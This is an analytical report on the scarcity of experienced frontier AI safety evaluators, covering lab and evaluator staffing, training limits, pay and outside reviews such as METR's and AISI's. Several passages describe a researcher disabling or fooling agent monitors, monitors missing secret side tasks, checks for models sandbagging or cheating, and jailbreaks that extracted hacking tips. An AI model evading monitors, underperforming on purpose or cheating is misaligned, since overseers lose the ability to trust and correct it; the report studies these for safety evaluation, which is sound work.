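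Far fewer people have been through several rounds of testing and release. In March 2024, TIME described METR, which then had 20 employees, as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. The labs' staff are mostly new. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the start of 2025 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so at least about 82% of its staff had joined in the previous 21 months. Its safety teams may have kept people longer than the rest of the company, but no published figure shows that.

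### Where they work

On these assumptions, five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) employ between 50% and 60% of all practitioners. Adding AISI and METR brings the share to about 75%. The table below shows what each organisation works on. Staff figures marked 2025 are the survey author's guesses.

| Organisation | Type | Staff figure | Risk areas and work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
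| Anthropic | Established lab | 119 in safety (disputed) | Biology, cyber, AI research and misalignment tests on Claude; filters for dangerous requests |
| OpenAI | Established lab | 15 in 2025 | Biology, cyber and misalignment tests; monitoring of its own agents |
| Google DeepMind | Established lab | 30 in 2025 | Automated tests and human attacks on Gemini; policy covers manipulation and misalignment |
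| Meta | Large developer | 5 in 2025 | Teams for preparedness, attack testing, alignment and AI security |
| xAI | Large developer | No separate figure | Some dangerous-ability tests, but no data on AI research |
| METR | Nonprofit | 27 technical | Autonomy and loss of control; tests of GPT-4, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek and Qwen |
| Apollo Research | Specialist evaluator | 19 in 2025 | Deception and test awareness, including in GPT-5.6 Sol |
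| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | 10 in 2025 | Control of untrusted models; Hugging Face investigation with METR |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | 15 in 2025 | Tools for examining models; assessor inside OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | No figure | Biosecurity; narrow reviews for Anthropic |
| Goodfire | Company | 29 in 2025 | Model internals; monitoring of training runs at OpenAI |
| Irregular | Company | No figure | Cyber; test environments for Anthropic |
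| Gray Swan | Company | 3 in 2025 | Attacks on models and their safeguards |
| UK AISI | Government | About 100 | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment |
| CAISI | Government | Fewer than about 33 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks in US and foreign models |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | 50 in 2025, in governance | Oversight of the EU's rules; technical help from METR on loss of control |

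Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. A practitioner at a lab can see training data and unreleased models, but usually knows only one company's systems. Staff at METR or AISI have compared models from several developers, and that breadth is more useful to a smaller developer whose model is unlike any of the labs' models.

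The two government testers differ a good deal in what they can offer. AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its attack team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found flaws that nobody published, because in June 2026 the administration stopped it from releasing its assessments. It has since been renamed CAISSI and lost staff, and in November it had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). AISI is due to receive another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

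Expertise is also uneven across risks. Among the outside evaluators in the table, METR, Apollo and Redwood work mainly on whether AI agents could escape or deceive the people in charge of them, and only SecureBio specialises in biology. A small company whose model is unusually good at designing proteins therefore has fewer evaluators to approach than one whose coding agent might misbehave. AISI covers both risks, but it is a government institute and chooses its own priorities.

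The most experienced outsiders are already busy at the largest labs. METR has six people inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If all six come from METR's 27 named technical staff, more than a fifth of that staff is working at one company. OpenAI has also invited in METR, along with Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months, equal to nearly a third of its 2025 staff, the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they need the same expertise that METR provides to Anthropic and the EU AI Office.

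### Movement between labs and evaluators

Many of the people in these organisations have worked for one of the others. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, founded ARC, the nonprofit where Barnes started her evaluation team. By July 2026 he was head of AI safety at CAISI. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, became CAISI's director, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

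Evaluators also recruit from each other. METR's staff page now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation while at Redwood. AISI draws staff from British intelligence agencies as well as technology companies, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes an agreement under which AISI may also exchange staff with its Australian counterpart.

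The labs hire from each other and from companies that make testing tools. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Fortune (2025) also reported that Google DeepMind bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the three founders of Humanloop, a London startup, and most of its engineers and researchers. Humanloop made software for businesses to test language models, and had told its customers in July that the service would close, according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*. Its customers lost the tool and the people who understood it, although Humanloop's work was mostly about making business applications reliable rather than looking for dangerous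 abilities.

Some practitioners leave their posts. Mrinank Sharma, who led the research behind Anthropic's classifiers, resigned as head of its Safeguards Research Team in February 2026. After such a departure, the company keeps the written methods but loses someone who remembers which versions failed and why.

Moves like these spread methods quickly, and evaluators often understand how a lab works before they assess it. Evaluators also sometimes assess former colleagues. None of the moves described here took anyone to a smaller developer, though news reports follow famous people and employers and may miss moves to small companies. A job change within the same group of organisations doesn't increase the number of experienced people unless a newcomer fills the vacancy.

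### The case that the pool is larger

The estimate of several hundred depends on a narrow definition of relevant experience. Security testers who break into corporate networks already know how an attack unfolds and what a safe test network looks like. A biosecurity specialist can tell whether a model's advice would help an amateur past a difficult laboratory step or merely repeats a textbook. Engineers who run large online services deal every day with false alarms, slow responses and decisions about when to shut something down. These professions have far more people than AI evaluation does, and on this view they lack only practice on one more kind of system.

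AISI's record is good evidence for this. In under three years, Britain assembled one of the strongest testing bodies in the world from weapons inspectors, public health researchers, code breakers and computer scientists. The head of its attack team is 25. Nobody in the field can have decades of experience, because frontier models of this sort did not exist before the 2020s, so a capable newcomer is only a few years behind the most senior people.

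CAISI's notice for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* lists IT-related experience, paid or unpaid, as a basic requirement, but doesn't require earlier work with frontier models. The agency is hiring under special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", though part of that shortage may be due to qualified people taking better-paid work elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

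Companies other than the established labs and evaluators can also build tests. In October 2026, Scale AI, which is best known for preparing training data, published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

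Security professionals can recognise some of the evaluators' problems from their own work, even if they have no experience of AI. When METR's team moved into Anthropic, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs commented that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he compares the arrangement with security audits in which two people find real faults in the areas they have time to examine and leave the rest unchecked.

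The accidents of 2026 support this view up to a point. A network engineer who had never used a language model could have found the internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular missed. At OpenAI, ordinary security skills were enough to trace the 27 June alert to an evaluation. But understanding why the agents' messages were a reason to stop took some knowledge of how groups of AI agents behave when a task seems impossible.

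Specialists from other fields may also lack experience with elicitation. A penetration tester can judge whether an attack is realistic, but may not notice that better tools would make the model far more successful at it. A virologist may recognise a dangerous answer without knowing how to get it from a model that tends to refuse. Both would need to learn elicitation, but they have much less to learn than a newcomer who understands neither the danger nor the model.

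Most people in the larger pool can therefore do only part of the job. A smaller developer preparing a hacking test could fill most of the team from the security industry, and would need a practitioner mainly to improve the elicitation, read the transcripts and decide what conclusions the result supports. For a biology test, it would also need a biosecurity specialist, since few practitioners could judge the answers alone.

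## Why the experience spreads slowly

A penetration tester or a virologist could learn elicitation by working on a frontier model with someone who has done it before. The organisations that offer this chance can train only a few newcomers at a time and keep much of what they learn confidential.

### Work that exists only inside the labs

Developers test and use a model internally before they release it, so outsiders usually practise on weaker models than insiders do. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the evidence included scores for three internal models that were better than any public one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) An outside team can test the models Anthropic has released, but if the next model cheats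 in a new way, Anthropic's staff will probably see it first.

Safeguards on live products are even harder to learn about from outside. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. He found that frontier companies treat safety research and production work as separate jobs. In production, a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Teichman concluded that nobody can study this work outside frontier labs, and that it requires senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to acquire.

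Some of this skill can be learned outside a frontier lab. A student can build a filter for an open-weight model and measure how many harmless requests it refuses. But the student lacks live traffic, and colleagues who object when the filter damages a feature they are responsible for. MATS recommends giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large model codebases so that they can practise working on software that many other people are changing. That recommendation makes sense only if part of the skill carries over from such practice.

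Access to the real system can still teach things that a copy would not, as METR's attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring shows. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a researcher playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR judged that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Someone who knew only that the researcher had succeeded would think the monitoring much weaker than it was.

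Labs mostly fill production jobs from their existing engineering staff, who already know the company's systems and standards. This makes sense for the lab, because an engineer who knows how requests pass through the product can start work on a filter at once, but it leaves outsiders few ways to get these jobs. MATS Research found that fellows with specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, have a better chance of getting research jobs. Evaluation skills can therefore spread through hiring more easily than production skills.

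### How many juniors a senior can train

Most of the technical organisations in the MATS study had trouble finding senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision and can set their own research direction, which rules out most of those who need training. A few large organisations had room for more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

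The study reports impressions from interviews rather than measurements. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical work. It also has an interest in the findings, because it runs a training programme and several of its recommendations would give such programmes more to do. Teichman told a reader that nobody had formally checked how well the previous edition, from May 2024, had held up. The supervision problem is still plausible, since employers have little reason to invent a shortage that makes their own organisations look badly staffed.

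An example with invented numbers shows how much supervision can limit growth. Suppose that 100 seniors each train two juniors over two years, half of those juniors become seniors, and 10% of seniors leave each year. Each senior then produces an average of half a new senior a year, so the number of seniors grows by 50% − 10% = 40% a year and reaches about 540 after five years. If each senior trains only one junior, growth falls to 25% − 10% = 15% a year, and the number reaches only about 200.

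| Juniors per senior, every two years | Seniors who leave each year | Yearly growth | Seniors after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 538 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 371 |
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 201 |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 128 |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 100 |

An organisation can't grow its pool of seniors faster by taking on more juniors than it can teach. If each senior trains four juniors instead of two but only a quarter of them become seniors, the growth rate doesn't change. The example slightly overstates growth because it assumes new seniors arrive evenly over time. If all the juniors finish at the end of their two years, 100 seniors become 181 after two years and 328 after four, compared with 384 after four years when they arrive evenly.

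Training also reduces how much testing an organisation can do now. If each junior takes up a fifth of a senior's time, 100 seniors with two juniors each can do only as much testing as 60 seniors without juniors. Even at 40% annual growth, it takes about a year and a half to get back to the original capacity, ignoring the juniors' own work. An evaluator with a model release in three weeks has a strong reason to put off hiring anyone who needs teaching. If the junior later leaves for a lab, the lab gets the benefit of the evaluator's training.

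Demand is growing faster than either version of the example allows. Anthropic's total staff increased more than fivefold in 21 months. A Massachusetts bill would add to the demand by requiring independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a demanding audit system, and that training more may take longer than many people realise.

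### Why employers rely on references

A bad hire hurts an organisation with few supervisors, because it takes up supervisors' time that a better candidate could have had. Employers in the MATS study therefore gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS suggests that mentors complete a standard assessment of each fellow, covering traits such as independence and speed of work.

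Fellowships help because they let an organisation watch someone at work. But employers said three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Some wanted four-week work trials instead, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. METR's *Careers* describes a much shorter process, in which candidates may do paid work tests and then a trial in the office that typically lasts about two days.

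Even when employers hire on references, people can enter the field without a previous safety job. In an online exchange about METR's recruitment, one of its staff estimated that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time in technical AI safety before they joined. Someone else recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, working on projects or looking for them. Both observations may be right, and together they suggest that it helps applicants if someone inside already knows them.

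Hiring a practitioner through this system is harder for a smaller developer than for a lab. The developer may have nobody on staff who has worked with the candidate or knows which references to trust. If it relies on publications, it may hire a good researcher who is not a practitioner.

### Many entrants and few practitioners

Practitioners are scarce even though many people are trying to enter the field. An April 2026 review of the previous three years' writing on AI safety recruitment found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Its author still expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programmes in 2026. Some of this evidence came from the author's own unpublished research. The review also said that the field lacked senior researchers, but it relied heavily on the MATS interviews for this, so it adds only a little independent support.

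An acceptance rate of 3% makes the field look more closed than it is, because the same people may apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to ten, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have about a 26% chance of at least one offer. In practice the chances are not independent, because programmes tend to want the same strong applicants. Many programmes also take fewer people than they have room for, so adding places alone would not increase the number of fellows.

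The main difficulty is finding a supervised job after the fellowship. If the field has 500 practitioners and each takes on two juniors every two years, that creates 500 openings a year, enough for at most a quarter of the fellows finishing in 2026. In practice, some practitioners supervise nobody, and some fellows go into research that does not require a frontier model. But a fellow who spends three months on a research project and then fails to find a supervised job does not become a practitioner and cannot train newcomers.

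MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. This suggests that the best-known fellowships bring people into the field, though less prestigious ones may do worse. The figure does not show how many of those people have tested a frontier model or built a safeguard. Training is also poorly matched to the jobs the field most needs to fill. Nearly half of the lab vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for information security skills, according to an analysis cited in the April review, but very few programmes teach them.

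Research managers are also in short supply. They need to judge other people's work and help them improve it, but don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves. An experienced manager from another field might therefore take some work off senior researchers sooner than another group of fellows could, but would still need someone with technical experience to check the test results.

### Findings that outsiders cannot read

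People without a practitioner to learn from could still learn a good deal from detailed accounts of real assessments, but the most useful parts are often secret. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Some of the removed material was so sensitive that METR had trouble describing what was missing.

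METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80%, which would help teach a beginner how to choose between several plausible interpretations of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers did the work. They can use what they learned about weighing such evidence in their next assessment, but they can't show the evidence to anyone they train outside the arrangement.

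Some of this secrecy is justified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many key details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expert judgement. An account of how a model nearly helped a tester make a weapon could help someone else make one, and attackers could learn what to avoid from a full description of a filter. The redactions in METR's report were meant to protect Anthropic's commercial lead instead. Both kinds of secrecy keep details from smaller developers, though they might be able to obtain commercially sensitive material under a confidentiality agreement.

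SecureBio and other outside groups that carry out narrow reviews need Anthropic's permission to publish their results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The six METR researchers with employee-like access don't need permission, and Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including details of model architecture. The arrangement gives six more people a close view of a lab's work, but they already belong to one of the most experienced evaluators.

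METR, like AISI, gives away testing software. In the first half of 2026 it released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. But the software contains no record of which results METR distrusted or why.

### Pay and METR's search for staff

METR's recruiting shows how these constraints affect a well-funded organisation. In the summer of 2026, its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was short of talent, not funds. It had around 35 employees and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, Business Standard reports. Barnes said she would ideally like the team to be many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Governments, companies and even religious groups had come to METR for help. It has since obtained commitments of about $71 million over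 six months, so a lack of money is even less likely to be holding it back.

METR had given its donors a more cheerful account in June. It reported strong interest from candidates and said it had hired excellent researchers, some from leading PhD programmes. It had also given full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors and recruited an experienced chief operating officer. These accounts are compatible, because an organisation can fill several posts well and still want many more people. They may also reflect their audiences, since donors like to hear that their money is well spent and an interview about a shortage may attract applicants.

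METR's staff numbers suggest steady but limited growth. It had 20 employees in March 2024, about 30 in April 2026 (according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*), and 35 by August 2026. Growth over the whole period was about 26% a year, between the 15% and 40% in the supervision example. These figures include operations and policy staff, so the number of people who can supervise an evaluation may have grown more slowly.

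METR has raised its pay considerably. An older advertisement for research scientists at METR listed a salary of $158,000 to $365,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) listed $285,548 to $503,116, which is 81% higher at the bottom and 38% higher at the top, although the jobs may not be identical. Another listing, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered up to $450,000, and much more for exceptional and very experienced people. For that job, METR wanted someone who could assess researchers' work on a range of problems and notice early when something was going wrong, which is the kind of supervisor that MATS found to be scarce.

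METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of leading labs. But labs can also offer shares, which a nonprofit can't, and early employees of Anthropic stand to become very rich from its stock market listing. There is no public count of people who turned down METR for a lab, and Barnes did not name pay as the obstacle. Pay is probably a smaller obstacle for METR than the shortage of suitable people. The evidence that pay makes staff hard to keep is clearer for smaller companies.

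Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost 13 of its original 42 staff in just over a year, including three of its six co-founders. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival* reports that Meta alone hired seven people from the company. Several employees left around the time they had been there for a year and received their first shares, after which leaving costs them less. The startup was well funded, having raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026). The same article reports that the coding company Cursor attracted one intern with a package worth $20 million.

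These figures concern AI staff in general, and safety specialists may care more about the purpose of their work. Thinking Machines also grew to more than 150 people despite its losses. Even so, a smaller developer that hires one experienced evaluator should expect larger companies to try to recruit that person, and should make sure others on the team can do the work. Higher pay mostly moves practitioners between employers. It increases their number only if it attracts people from other professions and someone has time to train them.

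### Methods that age quickly

People who do get trained have to keep relearning part of the job, because tests have to change as models improve. A test must include some tasks that a model fails, or it can't show where the model's ability ends. In January 2026, METR updated the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, but acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even the new set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month and solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

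By June, METR could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November it published a new version of the test with much longer tasks, and others in which success was harder to define. The report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), credits 11 contributors, including Barnes. That is a lot of people for an organisation of METR's size to assign to replacing a test less than a year old. A smaller developer that copied the January version would have had a test that already worked poorly on the strongest models.

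Safeguards also become outdated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. If a company improves its agents but keeps the same monitor, the monitor may therefore miss more secret tasks.

Some skills, such as checking that a task can be solved or interpreting a suspiciously quick success, are as useful with new models as with old ones. But someone who last tested a frontier model in 2024 has not dealt with agents that work for days or exchange messages with hundreds of copies of themselves. In the supervision example, outdated experience has the same effect as more people leaving. If the experience of another 10% of seniors goes out of date each year, annual growth drops from 40% to 30%, and there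 are 371 seniors after five years instead of 538. Rapid change also helps newcomers, because much of what veterans learned first is no longer needed.

### Whether AI agents relieve the shortage

AI agents can now do much of the routine work. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had a model read GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that this helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and that it caught many cases of cheating. By spring 2026, METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress took little effort to check. Much of the work of building a test environment or sorting transcripts is of this kind.

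Models still seem to be poor at deciding what to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its November update, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have been strict because they were judging possible replacements for their own work, but strictness alone doesn't easily explain why they found no design useful. The tests also covered public models, when labs already had stronger ones.

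Automated checks can also make an agent's work look better than it is. In March 2026, METR examined AI-written code changes that had passed the automated tests of a well-known benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. An agent building a safety test may likewise produce one that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing.

Interviewees in the MATS study expected this to make experienced people more valuable. Senior engineers could recognise and fix badly designed code from an AI tool, whereas juniors often accepted it, and someone then had to rewrite the software. Employers still wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, but expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought people who could start new lines of research would become more valuable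 within two years. Models have improved a great deal since those interviews, so demand for junior work may fall sooner than employers expected.

AI agents could speed up or slow down growth in the supervision example. If they saved seniors enough time to train three juniors each instead of two, growth would rise to 65% a year and the 100 seniors would become more than 1,200 in five years. If organisations instead gave the juniors' work to agents and halved their hiring, growth would fall to 15%. They would get more testing done at first, but fewer people would learn to recognise misleading results from the experience of producing them. An organisation can avoid some of this loss by having juniors score transcripts themselves before they see the AI's scores, though this takes back some of the time the agents saved.

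The same agents also speed up the research that evaluators have to keep up with. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, one year now brings as much progress as two years did before. An evaluator that uses AI to work twice as fast may then get no more done on each new advance than it did before.

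## What a smaller developer gains from outside help, and what it must still do itself

While practitioners remain scarce, most smaller developers will be unable to hire a full team of them, but they can have an outside evaluator do part of the work. Supporters say an evaluator costs less than an in-house team, can compare the model with others, catches beginners' errors, produces findings that customers and regulators take seriously, and helps the developer's own staff learn. The evidence is strongest for catching errors and weakest for staff learning.

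### Sharing the cost of a team

An evaluation team costs the same whether it tests two models a year or ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a frontier model properly takes eight people who each cost $350,000 a year. The team costs $2.8 million a year, so a developer with two releases a year pays $1.4 million per release. An evaluator that spreads the same team over fourteen releases from several developers pays $200,000 per release.

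That sevenfold advantage leaves out several costs. Computing power for the tests costs, say, $300,000 per release, whoever runs them. The evaluator must also rebuild part of its tests for each model, adapting tools and replacing tasks that have become too easy. If this halves the number of releases the team can cover, the evaluator's cost doubles to $400,000. The developer also needs its own staff to prepare the model, answer the evaluator's questions and act on the findings. Two employees add $350,000 per release.

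| Cost per release | Own team of eight | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | $1,400,000 | $200,000 |
| Rebuilding tests for each model | Within the team's time | $200,000 |
| Computing power | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Two staff at the developer | Within the team | $350,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,700,000** | **$1,050,000** |

Outside help still saves the developer money, but the developer's own team now costs about 1.6 times as much as outside help, rather than seven times. The saving shrinks as releases become more frequent. Excluding computing power, a developer with r releases a year pays $2.8 million ÷ r per release for the team of eight, or $400,000 plus $700,000 ÷ r for outside help. The costs are equal at 5.25 releases a year, and above that the developer's own team is cheaper.

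The example also assumes that the developer would otherwise hire all eight people. A company that would hire only three would spend $825,000 per release, less than it would pay with the evaluator, but get a weaker test. Such a company would have to justify outside help by the quality of the test.

Few actual prices are public. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR could make good use of about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, nearly twice the cost of the hypothetical team. But METR gets most of its funding from donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models. A developer therefore cannot persuade METR to work with it by offering a fee, and would not pay one if METR agreed.

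Some costs are well suited to sharing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described one in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Someone had asked his company for a hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To make it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost a developer with two releases a year $250,000 to $500,000 per release. If developers shared the flaws across fourteen releases, the cost would fall to about $36,000 to $71,000 per release. The flaws are useful only until they become public, so a small developer might get one or two tests out of them before having to buy more.

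### Comparison with other models

A developer can easily test its own models, but it often also needs to know how other companies' models do on the same test. Amazon is a useful example because it came late to frontier models and has published detailed accounts of how it tests them, though it is far from small. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which expert virologists average 22.1%, even with internet access. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29%, which the paper compares with 30% and 15% for two older Amazon models. The comparison shows that the new model is about as good as the better of the two, but not whether it would give an attacker anything that rival models do not already offer.

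Public testing bodies can answer that question. The Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3 for online use on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published a comparison with other models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

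Moonshot could have run the browser test itself, because the test is public. But it could hardly have made the same comparison with American models, because the two institutes tested those models with their safeguards switched off, and a company is unlikely to give a competitor that kind of access. This is the best argument for having someone else do the comparison, and it applies to a rich late entrant as much as to a startup.

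Such comparisons also show roughly how long attackers have had access to similar abilities. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* (2026) that AISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap AISI measured through most of 2025 was larger, at six to ten months. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older.

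A model that trails the frontier by several months can still add to what attackers can do, because the older closed models came with filters that users of open weights can leave out. The two institutes found that even in the hosted version, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### Catching beginners' errors

An outside evaluator, METR, found a mistake in Amazon's testing of its Nova Premier model. In 2025 Amazon tested whether the model could automate AI research. It gave METR the full transcripts of six research tasks, along with logs of simulations in which several agents worked together or competed. METR removed the artefacts of the testing software and rescored the research tasks by hand. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) that every solution either failed to work or did much worse than the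 reference solution. METR also noticed that Amazon had left its content filters on during the simulations, and advised the company to repeat some of them with safeguards off.

The same problem affected Amazon's hacking tests, which were not part of METR's review. In one challenge, Nova Premier worked out how to attack a program, but the filters stopped it before it wrote the final code. Amazon credited the filters for this and concluded from the full set of 40 challenges that the model's greater knowledge of security had not made it better at real attacks. That conclusion might not have held with the filters off.

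Six months later, METR reviewed Nova 2.0 Lite. This time Amazon supplied information to help METR rule out that the tests had badly underestimated the model. METR concluded that the model had not reached Amazon's threshold for automating AI research. The review relied mainly on Amazon's transcripts and scores, so it cost METR much less than running its own tests would have. However, a reviewer who works from the developer's results can find mistakes in the tests but may not learn what a different test would have shown.

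Another firm, Nemesys Insights, studied the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Nova Premier, it wrote 120 biology questions and had three experts score each answer. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts said it should definitely not answer. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that the model improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks, though it still judged the model below the overall threshold. Amazon's own automated tests had concentrated on biology and chemistry, so they were unlikely to reveal the improvement in radiological plans.

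These cases come from one wealthy company's own reports, and they don't show how many errors the reviewers missed. Outsiders can also introduce errors, as Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access showed. A developer still has to check the evaluator's work, so it needs someone on staff who can.

### What a favourable report is worth

An outside test can reassure customers who cannot judge a model for themselves, but critics worry that a company will cite a narrow review as if it covered everything. Amazon's reports give that worry some support. In the introductions to both, Amazon states that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release. METR's published statement on Nova 2.0 Lite covers one threshold, for automating AI research. Nemesys covered weapons, and had concluded that the earlier model, Nova Premier, routinely showed an ability that was necessary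 but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological threats. Neither report names an outside reviewer for hacking. The reviewers' published findings therefore do not support a conclusion as broad as "safe for public release."

In Amazon's defence, it printed METR's statement on Nova 2.0 Lite word for word, so readers can see how limited the statement is. Any developer can do the same at no cost, and can also list what the evaluator did not test and who produced the data. A customer who reads only the summary may still be misled, but a regulator or a large buyer will probably read further.

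### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers a reason to seek outside tests whether or not customers ask for them. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, places most duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

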